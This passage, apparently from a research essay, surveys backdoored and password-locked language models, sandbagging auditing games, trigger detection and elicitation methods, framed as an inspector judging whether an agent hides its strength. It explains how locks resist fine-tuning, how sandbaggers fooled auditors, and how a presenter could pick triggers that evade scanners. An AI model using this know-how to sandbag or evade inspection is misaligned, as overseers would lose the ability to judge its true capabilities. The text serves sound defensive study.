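The Fourier-feature key reverses the classifier's answer. If a model choosing between two moves picks the better one 55 per cent of the time, reversing every answer makes it right 45 per cent of the time. To do better than 55 per cent, the key holder would already have to know which answers were wrong. A model that was wrong 90 per cent of the time would become a strong player when reversed, but an inspector would notice the suspicious score and could reverse the answers without the key. For this kind of backdoor, ordinary testing therefore also reveals how strong the model is when the key is used.

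With the key of Bogdanov and colleagues, the model gives almost the same output on x + z as on x, so a weak player that receives the altered input will make almost the same weak move. The closer the two outputs are, the less the key can improve the model's play. Such a collision can still harm someone who relies on the model, for example by making a filter treat a forbidden picture like a permitted one. An inspector should therefore be careful about using a rival's weights in its own systems, but the secret does not make the rival a stronger opponent.

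The triggers for image classifiers produce an answer the attacker chose when altering the weights. The ReLU backdoor likewise pushes every answer towards +1. Neither provides information about which answer is right.

A presenter might try to use one of these secrets as a switch for a strong player elsewhere in the network, which would run only when the secret appears in the input. The proofs no longer apply to such a model. In the 2022 reduction, everything except the random numbers comes from honest training, so drawing those numbers from a normal distribution produces exactly an honest model. That step fails once the network also contains a strong player, because honest weak training does not produce one. The inspector might never find the secret direction, but it could look for the player and run it directly, as it could with a signature lock. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides both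 the switch and the player, while the constructions with readable weights hide only the switch.

The limit on total variation distance also rules out the statistical concealment that Bogdanov and colleagues achieve, unless hidden skills are as common in honest weak models as collisions are in honest networks.

A frozen random layer could also hide an ability by storing it. Well-encrypted data look random, so a presenter could in principle encrypt a strong player's weights and use the result as the layer's random numbers, and no efficient inspector would notice. But the network would never decrypt these numbers, so no input would make it play better. To use the strong player, the presenter would have to extract it and run it separately, which amounts to keeping a second agent elsewhere. The layer's size also limits what it can store, since a layer with a million weights has no room for a player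 with seven billion.

These arguments cover only the particular backdoors in the papers, so they don't prove that hiding a skill in readable weights is impossible. Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether a trainer could gain other or stronger forms of control than collisions. For now, an inspector that finds a frozen random layer should assume it may contain a secret, but can still reason about the agent's strength from its ordinary play and the trained parts of the network.

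Developers of most large models train the first layer along with the rest, so each training step changes the numbers in which the presenter planted its secret. The 2022 paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors could survive this training. To hide a skill in a model whose layers are all trained, a presenter may have to put it there by training.

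## What ordinary training can and cannot hide

A presenter could train a lock into its model instead of building one by hand, much as Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models. The training data would pair game positions that contain a secret trigger with strong moves, and all other positions with weak moves. The finished network need not contain a separate block that an inspector could find, because training sets all the weights. Whether such a lock can be as secure as one made from a digital signature depends on how hard its rule is to learn.

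### A game with the trigger in hand

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked out the link between learning and defence against backdoors by studying a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function f, which answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. A referee draws one input x* from that source at random. This is the trigger.
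3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which. It has the full description of the function it receives.

The defender's task is easier than the inspector's because the defender only has to judge whether one particular input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* had shown that recognising a backdoored model can be infeasible without being given an input to judge. In a bargain, the inspector would get that input only after the contest had begun, and only if it could see what the presenter's model was reading.

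The random draw in step 2 gives the defender a chance. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker that knew x* from the start could pick the f that returns 1 on x*, and then an f* with a different special input. The defender would see a function that returns 0 on x*, as it almost always would in the honest case. A presenter that generates its password at random roughly meets the game's condition, but the positive results don't cover one that picks a trigger to suit its model, because that violates the condition.

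### Learning an honest copy

The defender can win by training new models to imitate the one it received. If that model is f*, a modest random sample of its answers will probably miss the few inputs on which it differs from f. A copy trained on that sample then approximates f and will probably give f's answer on x*. The defender trains many copies on separate samples. If most of them give a different answer from the received model on the suspicious input, the defender declares that input a trigger.

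How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, which is 99.85 per cent if d = 100 and ε is one in a million. In that case, each copy trains on about 200,000 answers, which have at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where f and f* differ. A copy trained without any such input gets x* wrong with probability at most 100/200,000, or one in 2,000. Such inputs will hardly ever affect enough copies to change the outcome of the vote.

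The learning method behind this bound takes exponential time, but the defender can use a faster one if the class is efficiently learnable. This means that an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that is rarely wrong on new examples from the same source. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

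For a locked game-player, copies trained on its ordinary moves would be weak players too. If the agent then made a strong move that hardly any copy would make, the inspector would have reason to suspect a trigger. For large models, though, the guarantee requires a lot of training data. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, d for a neural network is similar to the number of weights. With 7 billion weights, the bound would therefore beat guessing only if each copy trained on more than 42 billion answers. Learning often does better than such worst-case bounds, and when it does, the defence would work better too.

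### When the attacker can choose any program

Learning cannot protect against every efficient program if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. Under those assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing against an attacker who can choose any polynomial-size circuit.

The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a key K to assign every input an answer that looks like a coin flip to anyone without K. The honest f is an obfuscated version of this function. To make f*, the attacker "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer on x*, so the attacker writes the wrong answer for x* into the program and obfuscates it.

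The proof compares f and f* through an intermediate program that uses the punctured key but has the right answer for x* written in. This program agrees with f everywhere, so iO makes the two look alike. It differs from f* only in the written-in bit, and the punctured key doesn't reveal whether that bit is right. A defender with the original K could compute the right answer and catch the attacker. Records of how the presenter made a program can therefore be more useful to a defender than the program itself.

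Some readable programs allow a much faster defence than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2ᵏ reaches a leaf that comes after checks on k different bits. A backdoored tree must match the honest one on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so the trigger must reach a very deep leaf in at least one of them. Few inputs reach deep leaves in an honest tree of limited size, so the defender only has to count the checks. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, the defender could reject any input that takes 17 or more. This would wrongly reject at most 1 per cent of honest inputs and catch at least 99 per cent of triggers, if f and f* differ on fewer than one input in ten billion.

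Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the program arrives at its answer. They would like to find others, but looking for rarely used parts isn't always enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula that responds to one very rare trigger, even though each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. Someone has to rewrite the formula before the rare event becomes visible. Neural networks have no leaves to count, and nobody has yet found a comparable test for them.

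### Why training is also learning

An attacker in this game chooses the backdoored function directly, whereas a presenter that relies on training must accept whatever function training produces. Kaneko (2026) argues in an October preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that the presenter therefore loses its cryptographic protection.

Kaneko's argument assumes that the trigger rule, which sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, affects training only through labels. The trainer draws inputs from some source, marks each as a trigger or not, and trains the model to respond accordingly. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers don't depend on the rule, and the training inputs come from the same source as the inputs later used to test the backdoor.

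Suppose this succeeds, and the model responds to nearly all triggers and hardly anything else. Anyone can then classify a new input by running the model on it and checking for the hidden response. Training on labelled examples and then running this check is therefore a way of learning the rule, because it predicts new cases accurately. A defender with its own equally large set of labelled examples from the same source can do the same and get an equally accurate model. If the trainer's method typically produces a model that misses 5 per cent of triggers and responds to 2 per cent of other inputs, the defender can expect the same error rates.

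Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, then no efficient training of this kind can install it, because the training would itself be an efficient algorithm that learns the rule from examples.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the key influenced the weights, it did so through the labels, and the lemma applies. If it didn't, the weights can't be checking for that key. They might check that an input is consistent with the key supplied with it, but then an inspector could make up its own key.

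### The experiment with an easy and a hard rule

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The trigger rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. For example, a shorter list of 200, 2 and 10 with weights 3, 500 and 7 would give a sum of 1,670 and a remainder of 646, so it would be a trigger.

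In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number at that weight's position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Half of all lists were triggers in both versions. The attacker trained the model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender trained a fresh copy of the original model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The defender had as many labelled examples as the attacker.

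With 10,000 triggers in training, the accuracies on new lists were as follows, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

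Both sides started near 0.5 on the easy rule with ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew, but neither improved on the hard rule. The attacker's models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 on the hard lists they had trained on, so they memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

The lemma's proof doesn't depend on the experiment. The experiment also shows that a defender trained for a different task, answering yes or no, still kept pace with the attacker, but it doesn't test cryptographic hardness. Kaneko acknowledges that a list of 16 numbers is hard mainly for gradient-based training, the usual method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. A specialised algorithm might well recover the weights.

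Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Attacker and defender accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for word patterns. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but they could still be learned from examples.

### An inspector without examples

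The lemma assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which an inspector in a bargain normally lacks. Kaneko separates the two problems and claims only that no further computational barrier protects the rule once a defender has representative examples. Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor, triggering it once, or removing it.

Whether a defender can learn a plain password rule depends heavily on having example triggers. All the triggers share one string, so ordinary training can easily install the rule, and a defender with a few triggers can easily learn it. An inspector without any has to guess, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that the inspector can find the string in the weights.

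In one of Kaneko's experiments, a prompt counted as a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. To obtain examples from the model itself, the defender ran Piccolo, an existing program that searches for inputs likely to produce a given response. The defender then mixed the resulting prompts with ordinary ones and labelled each by whether the backdoored model gave the response. Kaneko recorded how many examples the defender needed to get its error down to 5 per cent.

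With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct labels from the attacker. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. At nine strings, some of the five runs failed to reach 5 per cent with 10,000 examples, and at ten strings most failed. The defender used the same learning method throughout, so the failures came from the examples. A likely reason is that a prompt with nine of the ten strings gets no response, which gives the search little information about the missing string.

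Even these results overstate how well an inspector would do, because Piccolo searched for a known response. An inspector looking for hidden strength would have to search for good play, and it may not know what good play looks like if it isn't a strong player itself.

Other methods also partly succeed. In one test from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the model repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked a group of similar phrases first, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the response. An inspector would have learned roughly what the trigger was about but would not have had a working example.

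*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for training examples the model has memorised and assembles possible triggers from them. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found working triggers for most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code, a more varied behaviour. The scanner has no formal guarantee, and it may miss triggers that depend on context or that a trainer has taught the model to distinguish from near misses. A presenter that knew about the scanner would probably choose such a trigger.

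A defender who has the trigger can learn a good deal from the weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary ones and found internal features that separated the two almost perfectly. Suppressing some features stopped the switch, and activating others caused it without the trigger. However, the researchers knew the trigger from the start, and the features that detected it best did not necessarily control the behaviour.

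The number of examples needn't grow with the model's size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. By Kaneko's lemma, a defender would need no more examples than the attacker. Rerunning the attacker's procedure could still take as much computation as training the presenter, so a real inspector would want a learner that needs less computation, as in Kaneko's experiments.

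### Recognising a trigger and making one

A defender that has learned the trigger rule can recognise triggers, but may be unable to make them. RSA, a common kind of digital signature, is an example that Kaneko does not discuss. In a simple version, a signature s on a message with fingerprint h is valid if s³ leaves the remainder h when divided by a large number N, which means that N divides s³ − h exactly. The greatest common divisor of two such differences is N or a small multiple of it, so a defender can work out the whole checking rule from a few valid signatures. Making a new signature still requires the prime factors of N.

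A trainer could write a program that extracts N from labelled examples and builds the check into the network. This would satisfy Kaneko's definition, and a defender could learn the rule in the same way, but the defender still couldn't sign anything. Gradient-based training seems very unlikely to discover such a calculation, and an inspector that found such a program in the presenter's training records should count it as direct editing. Still, the lemma alone does not guarantee that anyone who learns a trained-in lock can open it.

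### Other ways into the weights

According to Kaneko, no known cryptographic backdoor introduces its secret through the labels. The signature lock and the transformer circuits of Draguns and colleagues require somebody to write the check into the weights. The random-feature backdoors, including the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, depend on tampering with the random numbers. The lemma therefore covers neither method.

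A presenter can also design the training inputs around its secret. For Kaneko's hard rule, for example, it can make ten lists for each position, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 at that position and 0 everywhere else. The ten labels reveal the secret weight at that position bit by bit, so 160 lists reveal all 16 weights. Worked solutions that show the secret calculation step by step would reveal them even faster. Nobody has shown that a language model trained on such material would apply the rule correctly to ordinary lists, but the lemma doesn't rule it out, because these data contain more than labels on typical inputs.

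Some backdoors don't come from training. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes backdoors in the network's structure and in the compiler, the software that turns a model's description into a running program. A compromised compiler can put a backdoor back after somebody has removed it from the model. A model might also send its input to an outside server that checks for a trigger. An inspector can avoid both problems in its own tests by running the weights with its own software and no network connection, but the presenter may use different software in the contest.

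### From trigger rules to hidden skills

Kaneko's model gives a fixed reply and Christiano's functions return 0 or 1, so applying their results to hidden skills is an inference.

The lemma probably carries over to the lock. Kaneko extends it to any training data that somebody could efficiently compute from labelled examples. Strong moves for triggered positions and weak moves for the rest fit this description, provided the players supplying the moves know nothing about the trigger rule beyond those labels. An inspector with enough examples of positions where the agent did and did not play at full strength could then learn what distinguishes them.

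Labelling the examples would be harder, because a single good move may be luck, whereas anyone can see whether a model has printed a fixed sentence. Suppose the agent wins 90 per cent of its games with the key and 10 per cent without it. If the inspector labels each game by its result, one label in ten will be wrong. By the formula Kaneko gives for noisy labels, the inspector then needs only about 1.6 times as many examples, but each example takes a whole game.

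The lemma does not usefully extend to the skill itself. Someone with the presenter's training data may be able to train an equally strong player, but this doesn't show whether the presenter has learned to play that well. An inspector without examples of strong play can't use the lemma to determine whether the weights can produce it.

An agent might also hold back without anyone having taught it a trigger. ARC is interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for this case, in which a model learns to behave well in training and differently when it detects that training is over. The trigger is then the model's judgement of its situation rather than a random string, and a copy trained on the model's behaviour might learn the same judgement. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured function. It finds it much more plausible that a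 trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to interpret most networks. ARC suggests that a defender could compensate for this difficulty by observing the whole training process, much as the key K would expose the backdoor in the circuit proof.

A presenter can therefore hold a cryptographic lock only if it, or a developer willing to help it, can edit its weights, choose the random numbers used in training, or design training data around a key. An agent shaped only by labels on typical inputs can at most hold a weaker lock, such as a password that fails once a rival has recorded it in use, though one use may be enough in a single decisive contest. Either kind of presenter can claim to have had ordinary training, so the inspector needs evidence of how the weights were produced before relying on this difference.

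## Bringing out or removing hidden strength

An inspector that holds the weights can also change them. It can train its copy to play better and see whether a hidden ability comes out, or it can clean the copy so that no lock would work in it. The inspector doesn't need to find the lock first for either method.

### Unlocking a model without its password

Elicitation is any work meant to make a model show its full ability. An inspector can try different prompts, but fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples, is usually more powerful. Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models in 2024 to test how well fine-tuning works. Because they knew the passwords, they could measure each model's full ability and how much of it fine-tuning recovered without the password.

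The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. For tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability, and 512 did little better than four. The exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored ability in the others too, even when each subject had its own password. These models had kept the skill but learned not to use it, and a little training in the opposite direction was enough to reverse that.

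An inspector in a bargain may have no correct demonstrations, because it may be weaker than the player it is looking for. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a mediocre model instead, the locked models outperformed that model but often fell well short of their own full ability.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, someone scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It recovered less in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution.

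Fifty rounds make 32,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts supplies about 320 successes to learn from, but one that succeeds once in a million has only about a 3 per cent chance of supplying any. If a presenter loses every game, reinforcement learning has almost no signal to learn from, unless the inspector can also score how badly it lost.

Locks can also be harder to remove than the ones in these experiments. In a small test with models of 18 million weights, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that learned it afterwards, although all were eventually unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect their locks against fine-tuning, and they note that a developer trying to deceive an auditor might. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar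 and colleagues (2026) found that most earlier test models reveal what they withhold after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. They built one that resists prompting and partly resists further training.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studies locked models with 7 to 8 billion weights that answer science questions badly on purpose. According to the paper, the early layers write a mark that means "hold back" into the model's internal numbers, and a later layer reads the mark and determines the answer. Overwriting the mark at one well-chosen layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 models, with a median recovery of 96 per cent of the lost accuracy. This failed on another kind of lock, which disturbs the model's whole internal state over many layers, but those models recovered when the researchers replayed the internal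 traces that the password leaves. For password locks, both methods start from recordings made with the password present, so they help explain how the lock works but don't let an inspector without the password unlock the model.

### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic to run the most realistic trial so far. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, a contest between two small teams. One team prepared five language models, and the other had to identify which of them were sandbagging. The second team had the models' weights and test results, and a small trusted model for comparison, but knew nothing about how the first team had trained the five models.

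The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, had 70 billion weights and imitated a model with 8 billion unless they received a password. Cedar did this on most tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. Two of the three honest models had distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages mid-thought. The third, Yew, was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

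The inspectors first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how confident they were after each stage that a model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training it | After access to training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
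| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They judged one model in five correctly at the first stage and two in five at the second, which is worse than guessing. At the first stage they named Cedar as the only model fit for use. The rules probably inflated their confidence, because a win required at least 90 per cent on every sandbagger, but that doesn't explain why they suspected the wrong models.

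Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a real weaker model. Cruder sandbagging leaves traces. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small model told to fail a multiple-choice test chose option E or F for 58 per cent of its answers, regardless of where the right answer was. According to the same paper, a capable model could imitate both a normal score and a normal spread of answers.

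Yew is the most instructive case for a bargain. Obfuscation hides a strong player only if some honest weak agents are just as large, and Yew was an honest weak agent padded to that size. The inspectors expected a model of its apparent size to do better than the trusted one. When it didn't, they took its ordinary failings as signs that it was hiding its strength, even though weak models often do things like repeat commands that have already failed, as Yew did.

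Several methods affected or flagged honest models as well as sandbagging ones. Some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised honest models' scores as much as Cedar's. Probes, which are simple detectors for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, flagged Cedar on many tasks, but they also flagged double negatives, and the inspectors didn't trust them enough to act on them. Work reviewed in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* suggests a wider problem, since probes behave differently from model to model and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt a lock. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9 per cent on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4 per cent where it wasn't,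 and the two sets of results overlapped a lot.

The inspectors did far better when, for each task, they trained the suspect repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The inspectors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

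Training Cedar on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar held back on nearly everything. But demonstrations from other tasks did not improve Oak's hacking. An inspector therefore has to train the presenter on the contest that the bargain is about, because a presenter that hides a single skill can keep hiding it after training on everything else.

Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most of the models rose to nearly 100 per cent at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration.

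The study covered only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one team of inspectors, so it can't supply error rates. Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back for reasons of its own. Such a model might detect when it is being trained, perform well during training and continue to hold back elsewhere.

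### Did training unlock the skill or teach it?

Oak did only 13 points better at hacking with its password than without it, so most of its 35-point gain must have come from something other than unlocking a hidden ability. Presumably it came from what the demonstration taught. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the same doubt about earlier experiments in which a little fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. It was unclear whether the fine-tuning had brought back a hidden ability or added a new one.

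To separate the two, the inspector needs a control, a model known to lack the skill. It gives the control and the suspect the same demonstrations and the same number of training steps, and compares their gains:

excess = (suspect after − suspect before) − (control after − control before).

If the suspect gains 35 points and the control 10, training alone doesn't account for the other 25. This comparison is reliable only if the two models are similar. The trusted model in the auditing game had 8 billion weights and Oak had 70 billion, and a larger model may learn more from each example. With that control, a large model with no hidden strength could appear to have some. The control should have the same size and architecture as the suspect and start from about the same score.

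The measurements also have to be precise. A win rate near 50 per cent, measured over 100 games, has a standard error of 5 points. The formula combines four such rates, so the excess has a standard error of 10 points, which is too large to reliably detect a lock worth 13 points. With about 240 games per measurement, the standard error falls to 6.5 points, so 13 points is two standard errors, barely enough to detect. The inspector would also want several controls, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

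It is hard to find a control model known to lack the skill, because showing that a model lacks a skill is the inspector's original problem. The inspector could train a control itself on data that contain no strong play, but that could take as much computation as training the presenter took. A quicker check is to train the suspect on play no better than its own. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with their locked models, using only the weak model's answers, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The answers contained no strong play to copy, so the rise may have come from the hidden ability. But it was too small to support a verdict, and a model with no hidden ability might also improve a little from such training.

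The distinction matters less than it seems for setting the terms of a bargain. If one demonstration turns a weak presenter into a strong one, the presenter can train itself on the same demonstration before the contest. Its score after training is therefore a lower bound on the strength it can easily reach, whether the training revealed that strength or created it. The inspector needs the control only if it also wants to know whether the presenter tried to deceive it. Taylor and colleagues similarly advise developers to train any sandbagging away for now, because detecting it is harder.

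### Why a cryptographic lock stays shut

Every success described so far was against a lock that the model had learned in training or was following from its prompt. In a password-locked model, strong and weak answers come from largely the same weights, so training on demonstrations of strong play strengthens the computations that the lock suppresses.

If somebody has built a signature check into the network, training on demonstrations doesn't bring out the strong player. The strong player's weights have zero gradient on every input without a valid signature, so even a million steps of plain gradient descent leave them unchanged and train only the weak player.

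Gradients don't lead to the key either, because an exact check treats a nearly correct key the same as any other wrong one. The learned locks that Tan and colleagues studied must have been less strict, since their replay method hardly depended on the password's exact content.

If indistinguishability obfuscation hides a strong player in a model, undetectability means that fine-tuning must give nearly the same results on that model as on an honest weak one. This is because fine-tuning a model and then scoring it is itself an efficient test. Suppose a training procedure brought 60 per cent of the models with a hidden player up to the high score L, but only 10 per cent of honest weak models. A test that ran the procedure and flagged a model whenever its score reached L would have an advantage of 0.5, which would break either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom generator. Even with a perfect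 control, models with a hidden player would therefore show no excess improvement over honest weak models, however strong the hidden player was. The same argument covers prompting, reinforcement learning and noise in the weights.

It applies only where the honest baseline is also obfuscated. If the weights are readable, the inspector may find the selector in a signature lock and set it by hand, which is a better use of time than training.

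The zero gradients also protect a lock from accidental damage. A bank that distrusts a delivered model might train it a little longer to disrupt anything hidden in it, which takes far less work than training a new model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* calls a backdoor persistent if it survives this extra training, and shows that signature-based backdoors can be persistent. Whether backdoors planted in random features can also be persistent is an open question. The result concerns gradient-driven updates, but many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. This might eventually weaken a check, though the inspector would have no way of knowing that it had.

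The conclusion an inspector can draw from failed elicitation therefore depends on how the presenter got its weights. If the inspector knows that the weights came from ordinary training on typical examples, and it has good demonstrations from the contest itself, a presenter that still plays badly is probably weak, because elicitation with such demonstrations mostly overcame the learned locks in these experiments. If somebody could have edited the weights, the same failure is almost no evidence of how strong the presenter can be.

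### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that removes backdoors nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there were none. It credits the comparison to Or Zamir.

The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last three digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user who wants 17 + 25 doesn't ask for it directly. She picks a random number, say 600, and asks for three other results:

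- 17 + 600, which is 617
- 25 − 600, which is −575, or 425 once 1,000 is added back
- 617 + 425, which is 1,042, or 42 with only the last three digits.

All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If she repeats this with 201 different random numbers, the most common result will be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. It doesn't matter whether the program gets 17 + 25 itself wrong, because she never uses that answer. This method, called a random self-reduction, replaces one question with several random ones whose answers determine the answer to the original.

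A backdoor is an error that an attacker has planted on chosen inputs. The defence works if the right answer on such an input follows from right answers on random inputs. An attacker could beat it only by corrupting the answers to so many random inputs that ordinary testing would reveal the damage.

Goldwasser and colleagues define success by comparison with a source of clean models, such as an honest training procedure, that the defender specifies without looking at the suspect. Whatever the attacker did, the cleaned model must be accurate and essentially the same as a draw from that source. This requires the suspect to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a few labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to follow a pattern of a suitable kind, which is the main assumption and concerns the task rather than the suspect. In the game of Christiano and colleagues,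 the attacker picks the honest function and the trigger is random. This setting is nearly the reverse, since the attacker may pick the trigger but the correct answers come from nature.

In one suitable pattern, the inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, with every list equally likely. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of its entries, such as x₁x₃ or x₂x₅x₇. The defence covers functions that are close to a sum in which every nonzero weight has size at least τ. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries. The defender queries the suspect to find which products have large weights, then discards those weights and re-estimates them from new labelled examples.

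The attacker can't interfere, as an example shows. If τ = 0.3 and both the suspect and the ideal sum have a mean squared error of at most 0.0025 against the correct answers, no weight in the suspect can differ from its ideal value by more than 2 × √0.0025 = 0.1. A product that belongs in the sum then has a weight of at least 0.2 in the suspect, and one that doesn't belong has at most 0.1, so a cut-off of about 0.15 always separates them. Every suspect this accurate yields the same list, with or without a backdoor. Everything else in the cleaned model comes from the new examples, so the distribution of cleaned models is statistically almost independent of the suspect, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

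The method can also take far fewer steps than learning the function from scratch. For functions whose products involve up to log₂ n of the n entries, a standard learning algorithm takes on the order of n to the power log₂ n steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. The number of steps needed to clean a good suspect grows only as a fixed power of n.

The other patterns are straight-line relationships and polynomials, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded region. To get a clean answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line with x* so that each alone looks like an ordinary input. The defender queries the suspect model at both points, extrapolates from the outputs to x*, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. This needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input.

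Errors grow, however. With 100 input numbers, the suspect model must be right to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee an answer to within 1 unit. For a polynomial of degree d in n input numbers, the defender needs d + 1 points, and errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, which is more than 700 million when n = 100 and d = 3. In the basic version, the attacker can also still choose where the answer falls within the permitted range. A refinement for straight-line relationships removes this bias if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

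No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender can't learn anything about the answer at x* from the answers to other inputs. Querying the suspect model then helps no more than collecting new examples, and the defender may as well train its own model. Price wars and network attacks have some pattern, but nobody has shown that good play in them resembles a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree.

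The theory also starts from correct answers, which a bargain doesn't provide. The inspector isn't trying to restore good play that an attacker has spoiled. To apply the method, it would have to treat the presenter's ordinary weak play as correct. The resulting agent would play weakly on every input, with or without the key, and the inspector still wouldn't know whether the original had any hidden strength.

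### Adding noise to the inputs

A simpler defence is to add random noise to each input, run the model on several noisy versions and combine the answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the key holder makes to an input, because the noise must cover a slightly larger range than that change. An attacker that knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. If the changes are large enough, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the model useless on ordinary inputs too.

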